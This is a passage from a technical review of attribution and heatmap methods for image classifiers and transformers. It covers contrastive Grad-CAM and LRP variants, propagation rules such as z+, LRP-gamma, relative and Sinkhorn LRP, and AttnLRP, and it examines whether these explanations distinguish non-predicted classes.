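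They also tested heatmaps on photographs of birds from 200 species, using only images in which the second-ranked species had a probability above 0.1. They kept either the positive or the negative regions of a heatmap, blurred the rest, and measured the target's share of the two top classes' combined probability. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Regions kept | Top class, original | Top class, weighted | Second class, original | Second class, weighted |
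|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Positive | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative | 0.428 | 0.271 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The original heatmap clearly failed for the second class, because the regions it marked as evidence against the species raised that species' share from 0.288 to 0.402. The weighted heatmap got the direction of the effect right, and the second class had the largest share when only that heatmap's positive regions remained.

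Eriksson and colleagues point out that such results are "very expected", since the method explains the same probability that the test measures. When two classes dominate, their weighted heatmaps are also nearly negatives of each other. The cosine distance between them is then close to 2, the maximum, whatever the quality of the original heatmaps, so comparing only the two heatmaps cannot show how good a contrastive method is.

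The original experiments left out images with one dominant class. Eriksson and colleagues added them and found that the contrast hardly changed the positive regions for the predicted class. In these images, the competing classes have similarly tiny probabilities, and their weighted heatmaps largely cancel one another out.

For an unlikely target the problem is different, because $\alpha$ is close to 1 for the predicted class. The review also found that gradients grow with the class score, and it estimates that the explanation for a dominant class will be about 3 to 4 times as strong as the others. If three heatmaps have nothing in common and the predicted class's heatmap, as a vector, is 4 times as long as each of the two for unlikely classes, subtracting it from both gives two contrasts with a cosine similarity of 16/17, or 0.94. The heatmaps for different unlikely classes would again look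 nearly the same, this time because each is mostly the negative of the predicted class's heatmap. Discarding the negative values would help, but only where the unlikely class's evidence lies on different pixels from the predicted class's.

An earlier experiment fits this calculation. To explain why a network predicted one class rather than another, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, backpropagated the loss the network would have if the other class were correct. This is equivalent to starting from the softmax gradient for the other class, with its sign reversed and divided by that class's probability. For a picture of a bull mastiff, there are 999 possible contrasts on ImageNet, and most gave the same heatmap, centred on the dog's face. The contrast with a boxer, a similar breed, picked out the snout. The face reasonably explains why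 the network did not predict a golf ball or a minibus, but it does not show what in the picture might resemble a minibus.

Near certainty also causes a numerical problem, since $P_t(1-P_t)$ vanishes as $P_t$ approaches 1. The logarithm of the odds, $\log \frac{P_t}{1-P_t}$, avoids this problem because its derivative is 1 with respect to the target score and $-\alpha_s$ with respect to each rival score, however confident the network is. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) uses this quantity, up to a constant, as one of three contrasts for Grad-CAM. The other two subtract the mean or the maximum of the rival scores.

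### What subtraction cannot restore

Sixt and colleagues accept that contrast makes heatmaps more sensitive to the class, but they argue that the underlying problem remains because the layers below the start still multiply relevance by the same non-negative matrices. In the rank-1 limit, only the total starting relevance affects the heatmap. Contrastive LRP and softmax-gradient LRP both start from a total of zero, so their heatmaps would be blank.

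A real network has not quite reached the limit, so the contrast shows the small difference that remains between classes. Sixt and colleagues compare contrastive LRP to their own subtraction of the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", where the difference was far too small to see before rescaling. Rescaling also magnifies rounding errors and noise.

The remainder may also contain only some of the original differences. In the example with two neurons per layer and no negative entries, the difference between the classes shrinks from (1, −1) to (0.064, −0.064) over three layers, and rescaling restores it exactly. But with thousands of neurons, some parts of the difference shrink faster than others, and the parts that shrink most slowly come to dominate. In a convolutional network, those parts probably represent coarse position. This would explain why contrast works so well for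 a zebra next to an elephant, and why Gu and colleagues admit their explanations for similar classes remain similar.

Sixt and colleagues predict that contrastive excitation backprop would lose its sensitivity again in a network with more dense layers, because the method introduces negative entries only in the last layer and the z+ rule would blend the result in the dense layers below. The prediction seems right in principle, but three dense layers are evidently not enough to remove the sensitivity completely, since contrastive LRP still separated the animals on VGG16.

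### Score, difference or probability?

Even a perfect contrast shows only how the evidence for elephant differs from the evidence for zebra, so it leaves out evidence that supports both equally, such as the grass in the invented example. This omission could be serious for a doctor who suspects that the second-ranked diagnosis rests on a scanner artefact, because a contrastive heatmap will not show the artefact if it supports both diagnoses equally.

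A contrast can also add relevance that does not support the target. In the LRP-0 contrast (0, −4, 3), the last neuron's 3 consists of 1 for supporting B and 2 for opposing A. A feature with no effect on the elephant score would still appear in the elephant heatmap if it lowered the zebra score.

The argument against explaining a class score alone is that adding the same function of the image to every class score does not change the softmax probabilities, as *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* showed. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs and probability gradients but very different score gradients. If a pixel raises all class scores equally, the score gradient marks it as important, while the probability gradient for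 that pixel is zero.

Subtracting one class score from another removes any function added to both, provided that the rule keeps the signs. In the two-class network, adding 1 to the shared feature's weight for both classes leaves the LRP-0 contrast at (0, −4, 3). Under the z+ rule with the softmax-gradient start, the same change raises the shared feature's share of the positive relevance from 40% to 44%, and subtracting 0.5 from both weights instead lowers it to 33%. Neither change affects the probabilities. Contrastive versions of the z+ rule therefore reduce this arbitrariness but do not eliminate it.

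The score may still have its own meaning. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* interprets it as the logarithm of an unnormalised density, a measure of how typical the image is of its class. Bringing this implied density closer to the real distribution of images made the gradients more structured and explanatory, and moving it away made them less so. On this interpretation, a heatmap of the elephant score would show what makes the picture look like a typical elephant picture, including features that other animals share. This is close to what people mean by support, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

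The same paper recommends measuring the results of masking tests by the change in probability or accuracy, not by the change in score. This is good advice for testing a contrast, but not for testing support. Reporting both numbers requires no extra computation, since the same forward pass produces them.

In experiments, the best output to explain has depended on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods of the Grad-CAM family did better when explaining probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients along a path did better when explaining scores. Results for plain gradient methods varied. Anyone who publishes a heatmap for a non-predicted class should therefore state which output it explains.

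### Choosing the rival

Probabilities are only one way to choose what to subtract. CASE, the contrastive method of Williamson and colleagues, uses the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on a validation set. It averages the gradients of their scores at a late layer into $\bar\gamma$ and removes from the target's gradient $\gamma_u$ everything that points in that direction:

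$$\gamma_u^\perp = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\, \bar\gamma$$

Multiplying the result by the activations and keeping the positive part gives the heatmap. CASE was the only one of six methods to pass the paper's overlap test for the two top classes on all four ImageNet networks. The subtraction could leave nothing if the two gradients were parallel, but this happened in none of 4,774 heatmaps.

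The choice of rivals limits what CASE can explain. Two of the three rivals for one of ImageNet's elephant classes would probably be the other elephant classes. A network rarely confuses elephants with zebras, so if an image shows a zebra next to an elephant, CASE would subtract nothing specific to the zebra.

When the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the formula also adds the rival's gradient instead of subtracting it. In the two-class network, the gradients are the weight vectors, (1, −2, 1) for B and (1, 2, −2) for A, and their inner product is −5. With A as the only rival, the projection turns B's gradient into (1.56, −0.89, −0.11). The shared feature then gets all the positive relevance, and the relevance of the one feature specific to B becomes negative. Classes that a network often confuses probably have more similar gradients than these, so the problem may be rare in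 practice.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, let the user name a target class and a rival. They decompose the activations of a ResNet-50's penultimate layer into ten visual concepts for the target class, and attribute the difference between the two class scores to these concepts. Each concept's contribution is its effect on the target's score minus its effect on the rival's. When the target was "beagle" and the rival was "English foxhound", several concepts were strong evidence for both breeds, so their effects partly cancelled. More concepts clearly favoured "beagle" when the rival was "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the network confuses with beagles less often.

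Reporting the two effects separately answers both the question about support and the question about contrast, and shows when a small difference hides strong evidence for both classes. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed the score difference more than removing random ones did. The method never passes relevance through the lower layers, so it avoids the blending there, but it also produces no pixel heatmap, only example image crops for each concept. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the contributions because the ten concepts reproduce the activations imperfectly.

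## Changing the propagation rules, from convolutional networks to transformers

Contrasting classes changes the relevance that enters the backward pass, but the layers below still blend the evidence for different classes. The propagation rule can also differ between layers. LRP-0 distinguishes classes but gives noisy heatmaps, while the z+ rule gives clean heatmaps that hardly change with the class. Since dense layers blend evidence much faster than convolutional ones, an obvious compromise is to use LRP-0 in the dense layers and a smoother rule in the convolutional layers below.

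### Signed rules above, positive rules below

By 2019 many LRP users had settled on this compromise by looking at heatmaps. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, called it a composite strategy and measured its effect for the first time. In their composites, the dense layers use LRP-0 or LRP-ε with a very small ε. The convolutional layers use LRP-αβ, with α = 1 (the z+ rule) or α = 2. The layer next to the pixels often gets the zB rule or a "flat" rule, which ignores weights and activations and spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its $n_k$ inputs:

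$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{R_k}{n_k}$$

Other composites use LRP-γ in the convolutional layers, as in the grid tests by Rao and colleagues.

Using LRP-0 at the top also prevents the sign errors that the z+ rule causes for classes with negative scores, such as class D in the small network. The z+ rule in lower layers passes on the signs that LRP-0 assigned, so the heatmap can show evidence against the class.

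Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared VGG-16 heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" on one photograph. When they used the z+ rule in every layer, the same areas stood out for both classes. Guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution did no better. Using LRP-0 in every layer also failed to separate the animals visibly, perhaps because the heatmaps were too noisy. The composites separated them. Without the flat rule, the "tiger cat" heatmap highlighted the fur pattern, and with the flat rule in all the convolutional and pooling layers it became a coarse blob over the cat.

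They judged these pictures and five more pairs of heatmaps by eye. They also printed the class scores for the five pairs, which helps because the cases differ so much. In one picture, zebra scored 16.87 and African elephant 16.28, so the network gave zebra less than twice the probability of elephant. In another, Bernese mountain dog scored 10.42 and French bulldog 2.47, a probability ratio of about 2,800 to 1. All ten scores were positive, so the examples don't show what happens when the target's score is negative.

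Their numerical test measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box around the target object:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, where one image can contain several labelled classes. The targets were the correct labels, whatever the network predicted. As a check, they covered either the object or the background, and the class score fell more when they covered the object. The table gives the average share inside the box, first for objects whose box takes up at most a quarter of the image and then for all objects.

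| Rules | Pascal VOC, small | Pascal VOC, all | ImageNet, small | ImageNet, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 10.0% | 32.2% | 12.8% | 54.7% |
| z+ everywhere | 16.3% | 40.3% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 23.6% | 48.0% | 23.6% | 63.2% |
| Composite with z+ | 30.6% | 53.9% | 34.7% | 69.0% |
| Composite with α = 2 and flat first layer | 30.7% | 53.2% | 39.7% | 71.4% |

On ImageNet, where each picture has one labelled class, the composite with z+ did slightly worse over all objects than z+ alone, but on Pascal VOC it nearly doubled the share for small objects. One would expect this if the composite mainly helps by stopping relevance from going to the other classes in the picture. LRP-0 also beat the z+ rule on Pascal VOC and lost to it on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to depth, since VGG-16 has more layers and therefore noisier gradients.

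The Pascal VOC result is the best quantitative evidence here for composites, but it bears only indirectly on non-predicted classes. The network was trained to recognise several classes at once, so the target classes were ones it was supposed to predict. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also did not measure how similar two heatmaps of the same image were.

### Regions change, details may not

Sixt and colleagues accept that the composite reacts to the class, but they doubt that it reacts in enough detail, because relevance vectors still align in the convolutional layers. They saw the same limit when they randomised VGG-16's weights. The composite heatmaps kept the underlying structure of the image, which only became stronger in some places and weaker in others.

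Suppose the alignment within each region were complete, and an image showed a zebra on the left and an elephant on the right. The dense layers would determine how much relevance each region gets, but the convolutional layers would always divide the left region's relevance, say, 60:40 between outline and texture, and the right region's 70:30.

| Target class | Left outline | Left texture | Right outline | Right texture |
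|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (left 10, right −1) | 6 | 4 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Elephant (left −2, right 11) | −1.2 | −0.8 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Horse (left 5, right 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The heatmaps for zebra and elephant are clearly different, with a cosine similarity of −0.27, while those for zebra and horse have a similarity of 0.95. The stripes on the left should count for zebra and against horse, but a horse-shaped outline with stripes gets the same 60:40 split for both classes. The fur pattern in the "tiger cat" heatmap could have the same cause. Explaining a second cat breed on the same image would test this, because the fur pattern should lose relevance if that breed doesn't have it.

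The composite did not produce even the coarse differences on ResNet-50, where the z+ rule also blends the whole image in the layers below the single dense layer. A recipe that works on VGG-16 may therefore not work on a network with fewer dense layers.

### How DeepLIFT keeps both signs

Of the methods with modified propagation rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the convergence. It explains the difference between the class score for the image and the score for a reference input, such as a blurred copy. For each neuron it keeps two multipliers. One, $m_k^+$, applies to whatever raised the neuron above its reference value, and $m_k^-$ applies to whatever lowered it. For an input $j$ that is itself above its reference value, the rule in a linear layer is

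$$m_j^+ = \sum_k \left( w_{jk}^+\, m_k^+ + w_{jk}^-\, m_k^- \right)$$

A stripe detector might feed two neurons, the first with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of −1. Raising the first neuron by one unit adds 2 to the elephant score, and lowering the second by one unit subtracts 3. The stripe detector's multiplier is 1 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −1, so stripes lower the elephant score.

Sixt and colleagues then removed the mixing, so that the positive multipliers used only positive weights and the negative multipliers used only negative ones. In the example, the stripe detector's multiplier becomes 2, and stripes now count as evidence for the elephant. Without mixing, the calculation splits into two separate chains. The positive chain multiplies matrices without negative entries, so it converges by the rank-1 theorem. In the negative chain every entry is zero or negative, but the product of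 two such matrices has no negative entries, so this chain converges too. The ablated version therefore failed, although it still handled negative weights, because the negative relevance never mixed with the positive relevance.

DeepLIFT still does not guarantee clearly separate heatmaps. On one of the collections of satellite and aerial images used by Klotz and colleagues, it separated classes about as poorly as LRP. DeepLIFT avoids convergence in a test with random vectors, which means that different starting vectors can lead to different heatmaps, but the starting vectors for two real classes may not differ enough.

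### Choosing γ to control the noise

LRP-γ offers a gradual transition from LRP-0 to the z+ rule, so one could hope for a value of γ that suppresses noise and preserves some evidence against the class. The work on value bounds by Binder and colleagues shows how difficult that can be. Their limit on the size of relevances under LRP-γ holds only if γ is greater than 1 and every neuron with some positive input satisfies

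$$\gamma^{-1/2} \sum_{j:\, z_{jk}<0} |z_{jk}| < \sum_{j:\, z_{jk}>0} z_{jk}$$

A neuron with contributions of 1 and −10 can stay active if it has a large positive bias. Their formula leaves the bias out of the denominator, which is then $(1+\gamma) - 10$. At γ = 9 the rule divides by zero. At γ = 10 the two inputs get 11 times and −10 times the neuron's relevance. The condition requires γ to exceed 100, and at γ = 1,000 the inputs get 1.01 and −0.01 times the relevance. This controls the noise, but the input with the stronger contribution receives almost no relevance because its contribution is negative.

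Such large values can be needed in practice. The supplement to the 2026 conference version by Binder and colleagues shows heatmaps of a tricycle for Swin-V2-Tiny, a vision transformer, and describes γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. In the same example, a nominal value of 10 was sufficient with "lifted γ", an automatically tuned version of the rule.

The main experiments measured stability. Binder and colleagues made 25 to 100 altered copies of an image, averaged their heatmaps, and compared the average with that of a second set of copies. On EfficientNet-V2-S, with 25 noisy copies and each average scaled to the same length, LRP-γ with γ set to 1,000 varied about five times as much as the gradient. Lifted γ at the same nominal value varied only about 60% as much as the gradient, so automatic tuning can remove a serious instability. Negative relevance also reduced stability.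 On ResNet-50 with 25 noisy copies, LRP-α2β1, which assigns negative relevance, varied twice as much as the gradient, while the z+ rule varied slightly less than the gradient.

Binder and colleagues measured how stable the heatmaps are and how removing pixels affects the prediction, but they did not compare the heatmaps for different classes. Stable heatmaps are useful, but a method that returned the same heatmap for every class could also be very stable. If automatic tuning raises γ to satisfy the condition for the worst neurons, it moves the rule towards z+, so class sensitivity should be the next thing to check.

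Other papers tune whole sets of rules. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, 2023) evaluates explanations on faithfulness, complexity, robustness and localisation, and on how they behave for randomly chosen class scores. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to tune LRP's settings for faithfulness, sparseness and sensitivity. It reports heatmaps that respond to class-specific features, but a search can score well on these three criteria without making two classes' heatmaps differ. A comparison between classes would be easy to add to the search, but it would also need a penalty for noise, because otherwise the search could select the noisiest rule.

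### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, avoid the choice of γ by removing the division that causes the noise. For a dense layer with $N$ inputs, their rule is

$$R_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k a_j w_{jk} R_k$$

No denominator in this formula can be close to zero, and the formula has no parameters to tune. The relevances now add up to some multiple of the class score instead of the score itself. Residual connections need an extra normalisation step, because otherwise one branch can dominate the other and leave artefacts in the heatmap.

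Relative LRP keeps negative weights, so the rank-1 theorem does not apply to it. But it gives strongly active neurons more weight with each layer, which matters for comparing classes. LRP-0 divides by a neuron's activation on the way down, which cancels the activation that entered one layer higher. Relative LRP does not, so every layer multiplies the relevance by another activation.

In the network with activations (4, 1, 1), the last layer gives relevances proportional to (4, 2, −2) for class A and (4, −2, 1) for class B, as under LRP-0. If we add a layer in which each of the three neurons has a different pixel as its input, LRP-0 passes the same relevances to the pixels, and the two classes' heatmaps have a similarity of 0.45. Relative LRP multiplies the relevances by the activations again, giving (16, 2, −2) and (16, −2, 1), up to scale. The similarity rises to 0.95 because the shared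 feature has the highest activation. The class score does not cancel either, so starting the pass from a negative score reverses every sign in the heatmap, as with the z+ rule.

These are consequences of the formula in a tiny network, and a trained network could behave better. The published tests do not show whether it does. Nyiri and Gibaru kept only the most relevant pixels of 2,000 synthetic ImageNet-style images and measured how often VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50 still gave the same answer. Relative LRP did better than the other LRP rules they tried. But they always explained the class with the network's highest output, so they did not test non-predicted classes on these networks. They also often ranked pixels by absolute relevance, which would hide reversed signs.

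### Relevance as a transport problem

A year later the same researchers, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), proposed a common derivation for the older rules in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. They treat relevance as a flow along the connections of a network. Conservation then means that whatever enters a hidden neuron must leave it, as with electric current. Many flows satisfy this constraint. To choose one, they take a reference $\rho_{jk}$ for every connection from the forward pass and find the flow whose proportions at each neuron are closest to the reference proportions in relative entropy.

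A perfect match always exists as long as the references entering each neuron don't sum to zero, and it is unique:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{\rho_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} \rho_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Taking the signed contribution $z_{jk}$ as the reference gives LRP-0, taking $z_{jk}^+$ gives the z+ rule, and a weighted mixture of the positive and negative contributions gives LRP-αβ. The derivation shows what the rules have in common, but Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that it neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful heatmap. Below the last layer, these rules also use the same reference for every target class, so the theory does not remove the cause of class-insensitivity.

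One of their new rules, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, is an exception. It compares the flow with the reference connection by connection instead of neuron by neuron. With a non-negative reference, its solution is $\rho_{jk}\,\varphi_k/\varphi_j$, where $\varphi$ is a number calculated iteratively for each neuron. These numbers depend on the output being explained, so the fractions in lower layers can change with the class.

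A small example suggests why this may not help. One input feeds two hidden neurons with equal references, and the hidden neurons support one class with strengths 4 and 1 and another with strengths 1 and 4, so both classes score 5. The z+ rule divides these scores between the hidden neurons 4:1 and 1:4, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.47. The Sinkhorn rule balances both layers and divides the scores 2:1 and 1:2, which raises the similarity to 0.80.

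Unlike the work on value bounds and relative LRP, this paper measured a non-predicted class. Gibaru and Nyiri compared VGG-16's heatmaps for the predicted class and the runner-up on 50 photographs. They ranked the pixels in each heatmap by absolute relevance and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The table also shows, for 200 photographs, how much of the predicted class's score went to biases instead of pixels, and a faithfulness score based on removing regions of the image (higher is better).

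| Rule | Share absorbed by biases | Faithfulness | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| z+ | 16% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 (adjusted) | 32% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Activity-weighted αβ | 10% | 0.419 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0.329 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn with negative evidence | 40% | 0.427 | 1.00 |

The usual α2β1 rule would pass on twice the relevance of a neuron without negative contributions, so the adjusted version uses the z+ rule for such neurons. The activity-weighted rule sends more relevance to supporting inputs when a neuron is highly active, and sends the rest to opposing inputs *with the same sign*. This resembles the flawed example by Bach and colleagues, in which stripes counted as evidence for an elephant. The activity-weighted rule still got a high faithfulness score, and on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network,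 it scored highest of the rules tested.

Eleven years after LRP was introduced, every rule except LRP-0 ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes. LRP-0 was by far the least faithful rule, and a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed its heatmap by 1.5%, compared with about 0.1% or less for the others. This shift is small compared with the change in LRP-0's heatmap between classes, so sensitivity to tiny perturbations probably doesn't fully explain its lower correlation between classes.

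The comparison uses absolute values, so two heatmaps with opposite signs would also score 1.00. This matters for the adjusted α2β1 rule and for Sinkhorn with negative evidence, which both scored 1.00 and produce some negative relevance. The comparison also covers only single rules, not a composite with LRP-0 in the dense layers. The faithfulness scores cover only the predicted class, so they can't show that z+ explains the runner-up well.

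### What attention changes

In a convolutional network, weights stay fixed after training and only activations depend on the image. A transformer represents its input as tokens, which are pieces of text or image patches, and calculates new weights for every input. An attention layer updates token $t$ with a weighted sum of value vectors from other tokens:

$$o_t = \sum_i A_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad A_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{i'} \exp(e_{ti'})}$$

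The match score $e_{ti}$ measures how well the key of token $i$ matches the query of token $t$. Both factors in the product $A_{ti} v_i$ depend on the input, so the ordinary rules do not determine how to divide relevance between them.

CP-LRP, a method from 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the value vectors. *AttnLRP* (2024) objects that this ignores why the model attended to a token in the first place. It divides the relevance of each product equally between the two factors, then uses a Taylor expansion to pass the attention weights' half through the softmax. If $R_i$ is the relevance of the weight for token $i$, its match score receives

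$$e_i \left( R_i - A_i \sum_{i'} R_{i'} \right)$$

The difference matters when explaining an output the model did not choose. Suppose a model gives the earlier token "dog" an attention weight of 0.8 and "cat" 0.2. Their match scores are 1.39 and 0, up to an added constant. Before weighting, the values for "dog" and "cat" contribute 5 and 0 to the score for "barks" as the next word, and 1 and 8 to the score for "purrs".

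| | "barks" | "purrs" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 2.4 |
| CP-LRP, relevance of "dog" and "cat" | (4, 0) | (0.8, 1.6) |
| AttnLRP, through the values | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| AttnLRP, through the match scores | (0.55, 0) | (−0.78, 0) |

Under CP-LRP, "dog" slightly supports "purrs". AttnLRP also shows that the strong match with "dog" counted *against* "purrs", because it drew attention away from "cat". This is the kind of evidence we want for a rejected word, but its size is partly arbitrary. Adding 1 to both match scores changes the last entry for "barks" from (0.55, 0) to (0.95, −0.40) without changing the attention weights.

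*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises a related objection, that AttnLRP's product rule can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. For the product of $x$, $y$ and $z$, equal division gives $z$ half the relevance and the others a quarter each if $x$ and $y$ are multiplied first, but gives $x$ half if $y$ and $z$ are multiplied first. Linear attention, a variant without the softmax, allows both orders, and the paper confirmed the problem there. It also compared explanations with leave-one-out, which removes one part of the input at a time and records how the output changes. Explanations that sent relevance only through the values agreed with leave-one-out much better, especially in the middle and later layers.

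AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in tests that insert or delete input features, but the simpler CP-LRP matched leave-one-out results more closely. Such tests score the explanation of one output at a time, so they don't show which method better separates the explanation of "barks" from that of "purrs".

Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework*, try to describe gradients, LRP and the special rules for transformers in the same terms. They describe the backward pass as a game between two players on an extended version of the network's graph. Gradients and the whole αβ family then correspond to particular equilibria, and a heatmap summarises the paths that the game can take. This could make it easier to see where two rules differ. Like the transport account, however, the framework only describes and compares rules, and does not establish that any of them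 responds properly to the class.

### Normalisation, residual connections and position

Transformers also normalise the activations of each token, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Doubling the activations doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Gradient times input therefore sums to almost zero across a normalisation layer, whatever the class score. AttnLRP instead passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged. This restores conservation, but the heatmap omits any effect that a token had on the score by changing the standard deviation.

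Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, $y = x + F(x)$, so relevance divides between the two branches. The direct branch passes relevance straight to the same token, which slows the blending. In the earlier example with two neurons per layer, each layer without negative entries multiplied the difference between classes by 0.4. If half the relevance takes the direct branch, the factor is 0.7. After three layers, 34% of the difference is left instead of 6%, but after twelve layers only 1.4% remains. Residual connections therefore delay convergence under such rules but don't prevent it, which fits the results on ResNet-50.

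The z+ rule also suits transformers poorly because it is meant for layers whose inputs are never negative, as after a ReLU, and transformer activations take both signs. Activations in ConvNeXt-Tiny also take both signs, and Gibaru and Nyiri found that the z+ rule lost part of the output there. LRP-0 was also no longer the same as gradient times input in that network. Methods for transformers mostly use signed rules, so the rank-1 theorem does not predict the extreme failure seen in convolutional networks, but it does not rule it out either.

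Attention alone does not account for word order, so transformers need a separate encoding of each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier LRP methods ignored this encoding, which violates conservation and loses the relevance of position. It treats each input as a token-position pair and provides rules for the common kinds of encoding. Position can distinguish two candidates. In "The dog chased the cat, and the frightened animal was the …", both "dog" and "cat" appear in the sentence, and their order indicates which animal did the chasing.

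### Tokens the model did not choose

A language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities, as it does with the class scores of an image classifier. Programs often sample the next token from these probabilities, so the token that appears in the text may not have the highest score. A user who asks why the model wrote a strange word may therefore be asking about a class the model did not predict.

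Consider "The keys to the cabinet …", where "are" is correct and "is" is a tempting mistake. The numbers are invented.

| | "are" | "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| "cabinet" | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Score | 7 | 6 | 1 |

With only "is" and "are" as candidates, the model writes "is" about 27% of the time. To understand that mistake, one needs to see the support for "is", which comes mostly from "cabinet", the nearest noun. The contrast shows that "keys" made "are" more likely than "is". As with images, a single backward pass can produce either explanation if the rules below the output divide relevance in the same way for both tokens.

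Choosing a rival needs more care in a language model than in an image classifier, because a vocabulary can contain the same word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. If the strongest rival of "are" is "Are", the contrast removes nearly all the evidence about meaning and leaves the evidence about capitalisation. Spreading the subtraction over the whole vocabulary has the opposite problem, because most tokens are irrelevant to the sentence. The question is clearest when the rival is a named alternative, such as "is".

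The insertion, deletion and leave-one-out tests of AttnLRP, CP-LRP and the rules for positions do not measure class sensitivity on language models. It also can't be inferred from vision transformers, where photographs like the zebras and elephants of Mehri and colleagues provide a known location for each answer. Sentences like the one with "keys" and "cabinet" would provide something similar for text. One could explain both verbs, replace "cabinet" with "cabinets", and record both verbs' scores. If the explanation for "is" is right about "cabinet", the score for "is" should fall. A method that gave each noun the same share for both verbs would fail the test, even if it had done well on the word the model actually wrote.
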